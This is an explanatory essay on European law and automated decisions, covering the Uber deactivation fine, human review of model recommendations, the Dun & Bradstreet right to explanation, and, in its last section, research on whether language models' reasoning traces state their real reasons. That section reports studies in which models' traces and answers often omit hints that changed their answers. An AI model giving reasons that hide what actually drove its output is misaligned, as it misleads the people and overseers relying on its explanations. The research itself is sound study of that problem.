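In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, imposed a much larger penalty. It fined Uber €824,990,000 for automatically deactivating drivers between 2018 and 2022 and for not telling them enough about it. The case began when the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organisation, submitted complaints from 171 French drivers to the French authority. The Dutch authority took over because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands, as the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990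 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* explains.

Uber's software temporarily blocked drivers it flagged for suspected fraud, such as apparently taking detours to raise the fare or accepting trips they did not mean to complete. It also blocked drivers with low customer ratings. The Dutch authority found that some of those blocks were permanent. *Automated decisions* (2026), by the French authority CNIL, attributes the finding against Uber to "the complete absence of human intervention".

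Uber disputes part of this, telling Reuters that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, that it never made them permanent without human review, and that it had never automated permanent deactivations. It also called the fine disproportionate because it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe over low ratings in 2021 (Sterling, in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). That figure covers only one year and excludes the fraud suspensions. According to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026), the authority calculated the fine from Uber's 2025 turnover of about €44.5 billion, and it amounts to 1.85% of that turnover, below the legal maximum of 4%.

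Uber has appealed, and by 8 October 2026 no court had given a final ruling. The European Data Protection Board says Uber has stopped the practices concerned. Sterling reported that PersonalData.io, a Swiss group that helped the French drivers obtain their data, is preparing a class action for compensation.

The fine gives less guidance than the Amsterdam judgment on how much human involvement is enough, because the authority found none. But the authority did count temporary blocks as automated decisions, although Uber says a person reviewed any fraud case before a block became permanent. If a municipality's language model stops Anna's housing benefit and an official looks at her file ten days later, she may miss the rent in between. On the authority's reasoning, stopping her benefit would still be an automated decision, despite the later review. The municipality could avoid the problem by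 having the model put her file at the top of an official's list while the payments continue.

### What a reviewer needs

The Dutch authority had already described what it expects from reviewers. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens published a draft called *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) in March 2025, and a final version followed on 23 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025). The draft is advice rather than law, and the authority stresses that it is not a checklist. Combined with the Amsterdam judgment, it suggests that a clerk who reviews a model's recommendation needs five things:

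- The clerk needs the authority to change the result, in practice as well as on paper. In Poland, advisers at job centres could formally correct the profile that software gave a job seeker. They rarely did, because the system recorded every correction and a trainer had warned them that they would "have to explain themselves".
- The clerk needs all the relevant information, including facts the model never received. For Anna this means her letter itself and, if something is unclear, a phone call to her.
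- The clerk needs enough time. The Dutch authority sets no minimum, since this depends on the decision, but it treats daily quotas as a warning sign.
- The clerk needs the competence to make the decision without the software, and should also know roughly how the software reaches its results and how often it is wrong.
- The organisation needs a record of how often reviewers depart from the model, and of the complaints and objections it receives. Without this it cannot prove any of the rest.

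Competence is the hardest of these requirements to meet with a language model. The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, expects reviewers to know which inputs matter most and how the output changes when an input changes. A clerk can learn this from a scorecard in an afternoon, but a clerk who has seen a language model's scores for a few hundred files has at best a rough impression. The authority notes that a reviewer who doesn't understand the algorithm would essentially have to repeat the whole assessment.

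That seems right, and it is expensive. If it takes 12 minutes to read a file properly, 300 files take 60 hours. A lender that uses a language model and meaningfully reviews every refusal will therefore save much less than it might expect from the model's price. It can still save time on approvals, which applicants have little reason to contest. The lender could also form a team in which one person knows lending and another has tested the model, as the Dutch authority recommends when nobody can master both.

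Public authorities face the same demand when they use software only to choose whom to investigate. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2024) advised that they may do this without a specific law if they first examine and address the risk of discrimination and a person then meaningfully assesses each case. The Belastingdienst, the Dutch tax administration, reported that the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens was concerned that meaningful human intervention did not always follow a selection, or that the tax administration could not yet demonstrate that it did. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens asked for a plan, due by 1 December 2025, to test all the selection tools.

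On 11 November 2026 the European Data Protection Board, in which the national authorities cooperate, chose automated decisions in recruitment as the subject of its joint enforcement action for 2027. The authorities that volunteer will examine tools that screen candidates, including those that use AI, and whether applicants can find out about such decisions (European Data Protection Board's *EDPB adopts statement on review of the Republic of Korea adequacy*). An employer whose recruiter reads only the 20 applications that a model ranked highest has good reason to start keeping records now.

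### Reviewers who follow a biased model

A lender can meet all these conditions and still have clerks who overlook the model's mistakes. The law assumes that a person with authority, information and time will correct at least some of those mistakes. Researchers have tested this assumption, and most of their results cast doubt on it.

*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025) reports the largest European experiment, by the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service. In it, 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from software. Some used a system that the researchers had programmed to be fair, and others used a generic system that discriminated. The professionals were equally likely to follow either one, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination.

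The fair system reduced gender bias in the final choices, although the participants' own prejudices still influenced those choices. In interviews afterwards, participants said they put their company's interests before fairness, and their answers showed that they needed guidance on when to override a recommendation. The result is more worrying than a similar one from students because the participants do such work for a living.

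Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) at the University of Washington found an even stronger effect in the United States. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, they asked 528 people to choose among job candidates in 1,526 scenarios covering 16 occupations. The résumés were of comparable quality and indicated whether a candidate was White, Black, Hispanic or Asian. Participants who had no AI recommendation, or a neutral one, chose all groups at equal rates. When simulated AI recommendations favoured one group, participants favoured it too, in up to 90% of cases. Even some who thought poorly of the recommendations were influenced by them.

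The 90% figure is the upper end of the results and does not describe the average reviewer. The participants also had no real vacancy to fill and no rejected applicant to answer to. But a recruiter with 200 applications and a deadline has less time for each candidate than most people have in an experiment. The study also tested a remedy. Participants who first took a test of their unconscious associations between race and status were up to 13% more likely to choose candidates who did not fit the stereotype. This effect is useful but much smaller than that of the biased recommendations.

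Both experiments tested an error that is hard for a reviewer to notice. A model's preference for White applicants shows up as a pattern across hundreds of decisions, but a recruiter sees one shortlist at a time, and every name on it looks plausible. The experiments provide much less evidence about mistakes that are visible in a single file. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens gives the example of software that treats a misplaced comma in an amount as a sign of fraud. A person would probably recognise the typing error at once.

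Some reviewers make the opposite mistake and distrust software that is more accurate than they are, which is known as algorithm aversion. A clerk who distrusts the model will override more of its errors but also more of its correct results. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. Teams tended to gain when the person was better than the AI, and to lose when the AI was better.

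As models improve, an ordinary clerk becomes less likely to make a model's decisions more accurate, which creates a problem for the law. For now, though, language models score borrowers less accurately than conventional models do, so a good reviewer has many errors to correct.

### When the model explains itself

The model's written reasons may help the clerk, who can check them against the file for mistakes, but they can also make a bad recommendation more convincing.

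In an experiment by Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, published in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), 308 people answered factual questions with the help of a language model. Participants relied more on the model when it added an explanation to its answer, whether the answer was right or wrong. They relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself.

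The task was easier to check than a loan application, because participants could look for the answer to a factual question, while Anna's clerk will never learn whether she would have repaid. The explanation may therefore be even more persuasive in lending, though the experiment did not test that.

The finding about sources is more useful for designing a review. The lender could require the model to quote the sentence in Anna's file that each statement about her is based on. If the model writes that she changed jobs last year, the clerk can click on the statement and see within seconds that she has held her job for two years.

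It would not have helped with the summary that left out her stay in hospital. Every sentence in that summary was true and had a source. The clerk could only discover the omission by reading the letter. A lender that wants clerks to catch omissions has to show them the original documents, preferably before the summary.

### Green's objection to human oversight

These findings fit the American scholar Ben Green's argument in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022). Green surveyed 41 policies that require some form of human oversight. He concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight required, and that the policies, by creating an impression of safety, make it easier for governments to adopt algorithms they should not use at all. When something goes wrong, the agency and the supplier can blame the official who approved the result.

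Green proposes an alternative called institutional oversight, rather than removing the official and letting the software decide. An agency must first justify using an algorithm for the decision and present evidence that people can oversee the algorithm in the way the agency plans. The public and its representatives then review the justification before the agency goes ahead.

European regulators have accepted much of this. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025), which supervises the EU's own institutions, published a report on common but wrong assumptions about oversight, including that automation does not influence human judgment and that systems combining people and machines work better. The law firm Simmons & Simmons describes in *EDPS Publishes Report on Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* how heavy workloads, poor training and unclear guidelines kept the Polish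 advisers from using their formal authority. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, citing Green, warns organisations not to shift responsibility for the whole process onto the reviewer.

But regulators still want a human reviewer, and there are decent reasons for this. One, from Reuben Binns, a computer scientist whose work the Dutch authority uses, is that a person can consider what is particular about a case, while software applies general patterns. If few people in the model's training data missed payments because they were in hospital, a person may judge better what Anna's missed payments mean, even if the model is more accurate on average. Such cases would barely affect accuracy averaged over thousands of applicants.

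The other reason for human review is that Anna can argue with a clerk, who has to answer her and can be persuaded. Her right to express her point of view means little if nobody with the power to change the decision listens to it. A review may be fairer to her in this sense even if the lender's error rate stays the same.

Green's objection is strongest where the reviewer is supposed to detect discrimination. The experiments suggest that reviewers are bad at this, and a test on a thousand files with changed names or addresses detects it far better. The reply is strongest where the model missed or misinterpreted facts in one person's file. A lender can test the model for bias before using it, as Green would want, and also give clerks the time to read letters. But it cannot reasonably answer a complaint about bias by saying that clerks review its decisions.

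### Judging before seeing the score

The information a person sees first tends to influence their later judgments, an effect called anchoring. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens cites research by Green and Chen in which people were more likely to call something a risk when they saw a risk score. A clerk who has seen Anna's score of 55 reads her letter as coming from someone below the threshold.

The obvious remedy is to have the clerk read the file and write down a provisional decision before seeing the score. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this kind of measure, known as cognitive forcing, in *To Trust or to Think*. They gave 199 people software advice about replacing ingredients in meals. People who had to think for themselves before they could use the advice followed wrong advice less often than those who received it with an explanation, but they also liked the system less. The measure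 worked best for people who enjoy thinking hard, so it would probably help some clerks more than others.

Recording clerks' provisional decisions before they see the score also produces evidence. Suppose clerks provisionally approve 30 of 100 applicants whom the model scores below 60, then see the scores and change 24 of those approvals to refusals. The score decided most of these cases, which bears directly on whether the lender "draws strongly" on it in the sense of *SCHUFA*. If the log shows that Anna's clerk first wrote "approve" and switched to "refuse" a minute after seeing her score of 55, she has the finding about one concrete decision that the Austrian judges asked for.

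This method takes more time, because clerks have to assess each file in full. Clerks in a hurry may also enter any provisional answer just to see the score. The lender can limit the extra time by using the method on a random tenth of the files, as long as clerks do not know in advance which ones.

### Override rates and planted errors

The simplest measure is how often clerks depart from the model's recommendations. A rate of zero over thousands of files is a bad sign, unless the model is nearly perfect. Otherwise, the rate is little evidence of whether review corrects errors. In an invented example, a model recommends 1,000 refusals, of which 50 are wrong because it overlooked something in the file. Two clerks each review all 1,000 and reverse 40.

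| | Careful clerk | Clerk who picks at random |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals reversed, of 50 | 38 | 2 |
| Correct refusals reversed, of 950 | 2 | 38 |
| Override rate | 4% | 4% |
| Wrong decisions after the review | 14 | 86 |

The careful clerk reduces the number of wrong decisions from 50 to 14, while the other raises it to 86. An auditor who looks only at the override rate cannot tell them apart, and a lender that sets its clerks a 4% override target will probably get more clerks like the second.

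To tell them apart, the lender needs cases with a known answer. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens suggests a form of mystery shopping, in which the organisation inserts misleading data or wrong outputs and checks whether reviewers notice. The lender could take old files, remove a decisive fact from the model's summary of each, and mix the files with the day's work. It would have to make sure no planted result reaches a real applicant.

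A few files with planted errors are not enough. If a clerk catches 10 of 40 planted errors, the best estimate of the clerk's detection rate is 25%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 14% to 40%. The planted errors must also resemble real ones, because a clerk who spots an income with an extra zero may still miss an omitted hospital stay. The best examples to copy are the mistakes that applicants have successfully complained about.

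The Dutch authority warns that monitoring can backfire if reviewers fear punishment, as the Polish advisers did. A lender would learn more if it used the monitoring results to improve its screens, training and workloads rather than to rank its clerks. It should also plant correct recommendations that look suspicious, so that clerks do not learn to object to everything.

A municipality that investigates people flagged by a model can add a few randomly chosen people whom the model did not flag, without telling the official which are which. The official then can't assume that there is good reason to suspect everyone under investigation. The random cases also help the municipality estimate how much fraud the model misses, though it needs many of them where fraud is rare.

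### A second model as the checker

Because careful reading is the slow part of review, lenders will be tempted to give it to another language model. A second model can compare a summary with Anna's letter in seconds and report that the hospital stay is missing. It doesn't get tired after two hundred files, and the lender can test it on thousands of planted errors.

How much a checking model helps depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the first model. Suppose the first model makes 50 errors and the checker catches 80% of those it can recognise. If it can recognise all of them, 10 remain. If it can't recognise 30 of them because both models share a blind spot, it catches 16 of the other 20, and 34 remain. Shared blind spots are common. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), a study of more than 350 models, found that when two models were both wrong on one set of test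 questions, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. A checker from a different developer may do better, but the lender has to measure that on its own files.

Using a second model to check the first does not change the decision's legal status, because a refusal made by one model and approved by another is still solely automated. The second model can only support a clerk who makes the decision, for example by marking the sentences in an applicant's letter that the summary left out, so that the clerk knows where to start reading.

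The clerk may stop reading once the checker reports no omissions, because that report is one more machine result to trust. The lender can test this by planting errors in files that the checker has passed and counting how many the clerk catches.

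## February 2025: the right to an explanation of an automated decision

Anna can argue with a reviewer only if she knows why the lender refused her. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (27 February 2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on how much a company has to tell someone in her position. The case concerned a phone contract that cost €10 a month.

### A refusal and a very good score

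An Austrian mobile operator turned down a customer, whom the judgment calls CK, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria (formerly Bisnode) had found that she was not creditworthy enough. CK complained to the data protection authority, which ordered the agency to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. The agency challenged the order in court, arguing that because of trade secrecy it did not have to tell her more than it already had.

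The agency had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court held that she could not understand from this how her score was produced. The ruling became final, but the agency told her nothing further. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcement, decided that the agency had already done enough, and CK challenged that decision in court.

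The Vienna Administrative Court asked an expert what the agency would have to disclose. The expert listed CK's data, the formula, the value the agency had assigned her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data get the same value (for example, all ages from 30 to 39). The expert also wanted a list of scores that the agency had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that CK could check the agency's account.

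The Vienna judges had good reason to want such a check. The agency had shown CK a score that gave her a very good credit standing, but the profiling behind the refusal had rated her unable to afford €10 a month. These cannot both be true accounts of the same assessment. The judges reasoned that if people could not verify what a company told them, any company could answer with false information.

### What a company has to explain

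The Court of Justice began by comparing translations of the GDPR's phrase "meaningful information about the logic involved". In the Dutch and Portuguese versions, the information has to be useful; in the Romanian, relevant; and in the English and German, both understandable and of some value. The Court treated these meanings as complementary, so the information must have all of these qualities. For "logic", the Czech and Polish versions use words that translate as "procedure" and "principles". The Court included both in its ruling that a controller must explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" to a person's data to reach a specific result.

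The Court called this "a genuine right to an explanation" of both how the mechanism works and the result it produced. That largely ended the argument over Recital 71, because the Court found the right in Article 15, which is binding. The Court also went further than the Article 29 Working Party, which had thought Article 15 entitled people only to general information.

A company cannot meet this duty by sending a complex formula or describing every step, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. With a language model, either would run to billions of numbers. But the Court also held that complexity does not excuse a controller from explaining. Anna's lender therefore has to simplify, and is responsible if the simplified account is wrong.

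In paragraph 62 the judges suggested that the Vienna court could find it transparent and intelligible enough to tell CK how far different data would have led to a different result. This is a counterfactual explanation. Anna's might be that she would have got the loan with one missed payment instead of two. The remark is only a suggestion about clarity, and a clear but false counterfactual would still not describe what the agency "actually applied".

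CK can use the ordinary right of access to obtain the profile that the agency prepared for the operator. If that profile differs from the score the agency showed her, the agency has to explain the difference.

Anna's lender could get into the same position while acting in good faith. It might answer her request by running her file again, and this time the model might return 62. The lender would then have a passing score for someone it refused, and on the Court's reasoning it would owe her an explanation of the difference. It could truthfully tell her that the model draws its answers partly at random.

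The Court confirmed that people can check whether the *data* about them are correct, but it did not give CK a right to whatever she would need to verify the *explanation* herself, which the Vienna judges had asked about. An explanation has to be true, but a person who doubts it may have to rely on an authority or a judge to check it.

### A test in four parts

The right of access as a whole lets people check that their data are correct and that the processing is lawful. According to the Court of Justice, the right to an explanation has a narrower main purpose, which is to let people use their rights under Article 22(3) to give their point of view and contest the decision. They cannot fully do so without understanding the reasons for it.

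The judgment's reasoning supports a four-part test, although the judgment contains no numbered test itself. An explanation should be true of the particular decision, specific to the person affected, intelligible, and usable to challenge the decision.

| Part of the test | The Court's words | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| True of this decision | The procedure and principles "actually applied" | A simplified statement is acceptable if running the system again confirms it |
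| Specific to this person | An explanation "of the result of that decision", and of which of the person's data the system used | The company must say how much the important items counted for this person, and not just on average |
| Intelligible | "concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible" | Someone without technical training can follow it without an expert |
| Usable for a challenge | The right exists so that people can "effectively" contest the decision | An explanation fails if it leaves the person nothing to dispute |

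The conditions that an explanation be true and intelligible have the firmest basis, since the words for both appear in the Court's formal answer. Usefulness for a challenge is the purpose of the right, and treating it as a separate condition is a modest inference. The subtitle of the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2025), also requires an explanation that enables the person "to understand and challenge the automated decision".

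A lender could dispute the second part, because "procedure and principles" sounds general and the Court cited the Working Party's advice that a company should find simple ways to describe its criteria. But the same ruling refers to a specific result, and a counterfactual about someone's own data is about as specific as an explanation can be. Austria's Datenschutzbehörde (2025) took this view within two weeks, writing to the trade association for financial service providers that an explanation must address the individual case, not just general considerations.

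Truth and intelligibility can conflict, because an account of a language model must leave out nearly everything to be readable. The Court did not say how much a company may leave out. Counterfactuals are attractive because they avoid most of this problem. "With only one missed payment, you would have got the loan" describes almost nothing of what happens inside the model, but it is either true or false, and the lender can check which.

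### Two letters to Anna

Suppose that Anna's lender has set up its model so that the same file always gets the same score, and that no clerk reads the applications. This letter would fail the test:

> Thank you for your application. We assess creditworthiness with an advanced AI system that uses many factors, including income, housing costs, employment and payment history. Unfortunately, your overall profile did not meet our requirements. Our system is confidential, so we cannot provide further details.

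The lender could send this same letter to everyone it refuses, though every sentence may be true and easy to read. Anna cannot tell whether her rent or her missed payments counted against her, or whether the lender has the right number of missed payments. Adding the model's weights to the letter would only give her a formula of the kind the Court rejected. The lender could also paste in the reasons the model wrote with her score. The letter would then be about Anna, but the lender would be vouching for reasons nobody had checked.

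The next letter would pass if it were true:

> On 3 November we refused your loan application. A language model rated it 55 out of 100, and we refuse all applications below 60. No employee took part in the decision. The model used your income (€2,400 a month), your rent (€900), your two years in your job, your letter, and two missed payments that a credit bureau reported for March and April. With one missed payment instead of two, you would have scored 61 and received the loan. With a rent of €700, you would have scored 57, which is still too low. You wrote that you missed the payments because you were in hospital, but your score is also 55 without your letter. If any of these details are wrong, or if you think we should take your hospital stay into account, you can reply to us. A loan officer with the power to approve your loan will read what you write and answer you.

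Anna can act on almost every line. If she did pay in April, correcting that one entry is enough to get her the loan. If both entries are right, she can argue that the model did not use the best evidence that she will pay in future.

The lender can write this letter honestly only if it has run Anna's file with one missed payment and got 61, then run it without her letter and got 55. If an employee made those numbers up, the letter would read just as well, and Anna would have no way to tell.

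Even if the letter is accurate, a strict judge might find it insufficient. The numbers show what the model did with Anna's data, but not the principle on which it disregards a hospital stay. The lender probably can't truthfully state such a principle, because nobody wrote one. Paragraph 62 suggests that the numbers may be enough, but it leaves the decision to national courts.

The letter would also be harder to write if the model drew its scores at random. A true explanation would then have to include the fact that Anna's unchanged application sometimes passes, which would give her a strong reason to contest the refusal.

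### A German court orders something similar

Two months after the judgment, a Bavarian regional court required a credit agency to give explanations much like the second letter. The case, LG Bayreuth's *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025), concerned a woman who had applied to several banks for consumer loans of about €2,500 to €3,000 and was refused each time, sometimes without a reason. The agency must tell her each score it sent to these banks, the data used to calculate it, and what the score would have been without each item of data.

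If removing any one of several similar items leaves the score unchanged, the agency has to group them and state the score without the whole group. Suppose a model deducts the same number of points for one missed payment as for several. Removing one of three missed payments would not change the score, but removing all three would raise it.

| What the model sees | Anna's score |
|---|---|
| Everything | 55 |
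| Everything except the March payment | 55 |
| Everything except the April payment | 55 |
| Everything except both payments | 68 |

Taken one at a time, the missed payments seem harmless, although together they cost her the loan.

The Bayreuth court cited paragraph 62, but leaving an item out is different from changing it. On a scorecard, an omitted item adds no points. If the lender deletes Anna's rent from a language model's prompt, the missing information may itself make the decision less favourable to her. She learns more if the lender replaces her rent with a realistic alternative, such as €700.

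The court awarded the woman €3,000 for her feeling of powerlessness at not knowing which data counted for or against her, although it thought the banks might well have refused her even if the agency had followed the rules. It also presumed that companies that pay for a score are guided by it, unless the agency shows otherwise. This is a first-instance judgment, and the appeal courts in Nuremberg and Munich have been less generous to claimants.

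### Who gets to see a trade secret

Under *Dun & Bradstreet*, a company that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret has to give the allegedly protected information to the supervisory authority or the court, which weighs the interests in that case and decides how much the person affected may see. The same applies if the explanation would reveal other people's data, such as the scores that the Vienna expert wanted for comparison.

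An Austrian provision generally denied access when disclosure would endanger a business secret of the controller or a third party. The Court of Justice held that the GDPR precludes such a rule, because the interests must be balanced case by case and a member state cannot decide the result in advance. In the SyRI case, the Dutch state withheld its model even from the judges. A credit agency that withholds its model from the judges now violates the procedure the Court laid down.

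The judges in Bayreuth thought the right kind of explanation would avoid most conflicts over secrecy. They reasoned that telling people what their score would be without each item helps them and does not let anyone rebuild the system, whereas the formula would be useless to them and valuable to a competitor. That is a little optimistic for simple scorecards, where the change in score reveals exactly how many points an item is worth, so a few hundred customers who pooled their answers could reconstruct a good part of the scorecard. The court added that the agency's market position probably depends less on its program than on the many companies that report data to it.

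Lenders that use language models have less to fear from disclosure. Hundreds of letters like Anna's would reveal the threshold and roughly how the model treats missed payments, but they would not let a competitor copy the model.

### When the model belongs to a supplier

A lender that rents its model can still write the second letter if it can run Anna's file again on the same version of the model. It has her file, its own prompt, the threshold and the stored result, but it cannot see any instructions the supplier adds to the prompt.

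If the supplier instructs the model to be cautious about people with recent arrears, that instruction is part of the procedure "actually applied" to the applicant, but the lender cannot describe it because it has never read the instruction.

The Court did not consider a controller that cannot explain a system it has bought. It also made no exception for such a controller, and an exception would reopen the gap that the Court closed in *SCHUFA*. The lender should therefore expect to be held responsible for whatever it cannot find out about the system. The supplier's secrecy does not help the lender, since the Austrian provision that the Court rejected also protected third parties' secrets.

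Anna cannot demand anything from a supplier that only processes data for the lender, but Article 58 of the GDPR allows an authority to obtain all the information it needs from processors as well as controllers. Its staff must keep what they learn confidential. The authority could read the hidden instructions, compare them with the lender's letter and tell Anna whether the letter is accurate. For a court case, the lender would be wise to have a contract that obliges the supplier to submit the same material to the judge.

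### What Austrian courts have done since

On 28 May 2025 the Federal Administrative Court applied the judgment to another credit agency's customer file, in a case that began with a complaint in December 2018. According to PPC Land's *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions*, the agency had sent the complainant a three-page answer and denied making any automated decisions. It emerged during the proceedings that the agency had supplied companies with a score of 2.02 and a "traffic light score" of 2 in 2016 and 2018, both meaning very good creditworthiness.

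The agency claimed trade secrecy but did not specify which information was secret and, despite repeated requests, did not submit it to the court. The court rejected the claim and gave the agency four weeks to explain the procedure and principles it had applied. It also found "providing credit information" too vague a statement of why the agency used the data.

The complainant might have a harder time today, because the Verwaltungsgerichtshof has required a concrete automated decision about the person since December 2025 and by June 2026 called this settled case law. Someone with very good scores may struggle to identify a decision that harmed them.

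This condition also lets lenders avoid explaining a score. If a clerk really reviews Anna's file and refuses the loan, then on the Austrian reading Anna loses her right to an explanation of the score under Article 15(1)(h), even though the clerk may have followed the model on exactly the point she wants to dispute. The GDPR requires this information "at least" for automated decisions. That wording could be read more generously, but the Austrian judges have not done so.

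An explanation does not make an unlawful decision lawful, either. In September 2025 the Datenschutzbehörde found that the credit agency KSV1870 had breached Article 22 by automatically calculating a man's "RiskIndicator" and passing it on, and that it had also failed in its duty to inform him. According to datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe*, KSV1870 may no longer calculate and pass on scores about him for use in automated decisions unless he consents.

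Another Austrian case may determine how minor a decision can be and still require an explanation. In *Dun & Bradstreet* the Court of Justice did not examine whether losing a €10 phone contract affects someone significantly. A consumer association has since sued the online shop Universal Versand, and the Court must now decide whether automatically refusing to let a customer pay later or in instalments falls under Article 22, as MLex's *EU judges to weigh if online payment refusals on credit scores breach GDPR* (2025) reports.

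### Yettel Bulgaria and the source code

A Bulgarian case concerns much more than the right to an explanation. The phone company Yettel sued a customer over unpaid bills, and the customer objected that an automated system had calculated them (Inside Global Tech, *CJEU Receives Questions on the AI Act Relating to Automated Decision Making*, 2025). In November 2024 the Sofia District Court referred 17 questions to the Court of Justice as case C-806/24. The Court had not decided them by 25 May 2026, the date of Smith's *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts* (2026).

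The questions in *Case C-806/24, YETTEL BULGARIA* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2025) rely on consumer law and on Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, which gives a separate right to an explanation for certain AI systems. None of them mentions the GDPR, and several are only about how much Yettel may charge for ending a contract early. Smith thinks the case cannot succeed under Article 86, at least for now.

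Two of the Sofia court's other questions would matter to Anna. The first is whether a judge may demand "the black box data, the source code and the algorithm" behind an automated decision. The second is whether a consumer can be ordered to pay part of the legal costs if the company explained its algorithm only after it sued. If so, it would be risky for Anna to contest a decision she does not yet understand.

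An expert could probably settle a dispute over a phone bill by reading the source code, which shows how the company calculates each charge. Source code would explain much less about Anna's loan, because the code that runs a language model performs the same operations whether the model is rating a borrower or writing a poem. A judge who wanted to know why Anna scored 55 would learn more by ordering that an expert be allowed to rerun her file with one fact changed at a time.

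## 2023 to 2026: whether a model's stated reasons are its real reasons

The Court of Justice requires an explanation of the procedure "actually applied" to Anna's data. The easiest explanation to send her is the paragraph that the model wrote with her score, but it is good enough only if it is faithful, meaning it names the factors that really produced the 55. Since 2023 researchers have been measuring how often such explanations are faithful.

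### Reasons written before and after the score

In Anna's first application, the model generated the score before the reasons, so the reasons cannot have influenced the score. It wrote them as a continuation of text that already included "55". In the one run in five that gives her 62, the model would probably use the same file to explain why she is a fairly good risk.

A reasoning trace comes before the score and can influence it. But Anna's whole file is still in the prompt when the model generates the score, so her name or address can affect the result without appearing in the trace. Either detail can also affect the trace itself, for example by making the model describe the same rent as manageable or as worrying.

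Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, describe three ways in which a trace can mislead its reader, and a test for each:

- The model may have settled on an answer before it writes the trace, which then only justifies it. To detect this, researchers plant a cue in the prompt and check whether the trace mentions it.
- Writing the trace may help the model calculate, although the words do not describe the calculation. Researchers damage the trace and see whether the answer gets worse.
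- The exact wording may carry hidden information. Researchers paraphrase the trace and see whether performance drops.

### The hint test

Most published figures come from the test with planted cues. Suppose a researcher takes 1,000 loan files that a model refuses, adds the sentence "A senior colleague would approve this applicant" to each, and runs them again. The model now approves 80. If 20 of those 80 traces mention the colleague, the disclosure rate is 25%. The other 920 files are excluded because the cue did not change those decisions. The rate therefore means that three-quarters of the traces omitted the cue when it changed the decision, not that three-quarters of all explanations are false.

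According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. They gave models prompts in which the answers followed a positional pattern, or in which a supposed expert suggested an answer. The models' answers shifted towards the suggestion, but their explanations did not mention it.

The traces of later models, which developers train to reason at length, also often omit what influenced the answer. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic tested such models in "Reasoning models don't always say what they think" by putting six kinds of hint into exam questions, including a professor's opinion and an answer that the model was not supposed to have. According to Young, traces from Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned a hint that had influenced the answer only 25% of the time, and traces from the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. The unfaithful traces were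 also longer than the faithful ones, so Anna shouldn't trust an explanation just because it is detailed.

Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models and found rates of mentioning the hint from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training method predicted its rate better than its size did. A lender therefore can't rely on a general figure and would have to measure its own model. The result would also depend on how the lender decides what counts as a mention, since three methods of classifying the same texts gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

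### What the trace contains and the answer leaves out

A lender would normally send Anna the visible answer, not the trace. In a second study of the same 12 models, *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) searched both the answer and the trace for words related to the hint. The table covers 10,506 cases in which a model gave the wrong answer that the hint suggested.

| Where the hint appears | Share of cases |
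|---|---|
| Trace and visible answer | 32.4% |
| Trace only | 55.4% |
| Visible answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

Someone who read only the answers would have seen the hint mentioned in about a third of cases. None of the 819 answers from OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it. For DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, which had the highest disclosure rate in the first study, the hint appeared in the trace but not in the answer 92.5% of the time.

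The figures for traces are probably too high, because a search for words such as "professor" also counts traces that merely repeat the question. The search can also miss paraphrases in the answers, but it would have to miss a great many to account for the whole difference between traces and answers.

A lender may not be able to get the model's reasoning trace. In May 2026 OpenAI gave customers only summaries, according to *Beyond Training* (2026), which lists what AI suppliers document about their products. Anthropic offered full traces or summaries, but its Fable and Mythos models provided neither by default. A summary, too, may omit the factor that mattered to the decision.

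### Unfaithful or only incomplete?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that the hint test is too strict. A trace compresses a very large calculation into a few paragraphs, so it must leave things out, but what it includes may still be accurate. They replaced each trace that had failed the hint test with three dots. In many of their settings, this changed more than 20% of the answers, so those traces had contributed to the result even though they did not mention the hint.

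They also generated many traces for each question. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the chance that at least one of 16 traces mentioned it was close to 90% for a small Google model and below 50% for two other models. When the hint was hidden in metadata or in a visual mark, generating more traces hardly raised the chance for any of the three.

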